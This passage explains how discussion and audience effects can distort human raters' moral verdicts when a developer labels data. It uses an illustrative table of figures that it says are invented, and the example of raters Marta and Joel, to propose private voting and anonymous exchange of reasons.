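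To find out how discussion affects moral labels, a developer would have to vary the reasons and the audience separately. The figures in this table are invented.

| What raters do before the final verdict | Who sees the verdict | Share saying "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody in the group | 60% |
| Read other raters' anonymous arguments | Nobody in the group | 45% |
| Nothing | The whole group | 75% |
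| Discuss the case | The whole group | 62% |

The arguments made raters 15 points more lenient, and the audience made them 15 points more severe, so a developer who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that discussion hardly matters. A fifth group that discussed the case and then voted privately would show whether private voting is enough to remove the effect of the audience.

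A private final vote lets Marta report her real opinion, but it doesn't make her share her reasons during the discussion. If she says nothing about the food going to waste, Joel may never think of it, and his vote will be sincere but uninformed. Marta may also argue so well for the respectable answer that she starts to believe it.

The arguments therefore need as much protection as the votes. Raters could give a first verdict privately and write down their reasons, then read a shuffled selection of other people's reasons, without names or a running vote count. They would give their final verdict under a code that neither the group nor the client could trace to them. A random half of the raters could answer again the following week without seeing the arguments. The developer should ask every rater for the best argument on each side, so that Marta can make the case for taking the sandwiches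 without admitting that she believes it.
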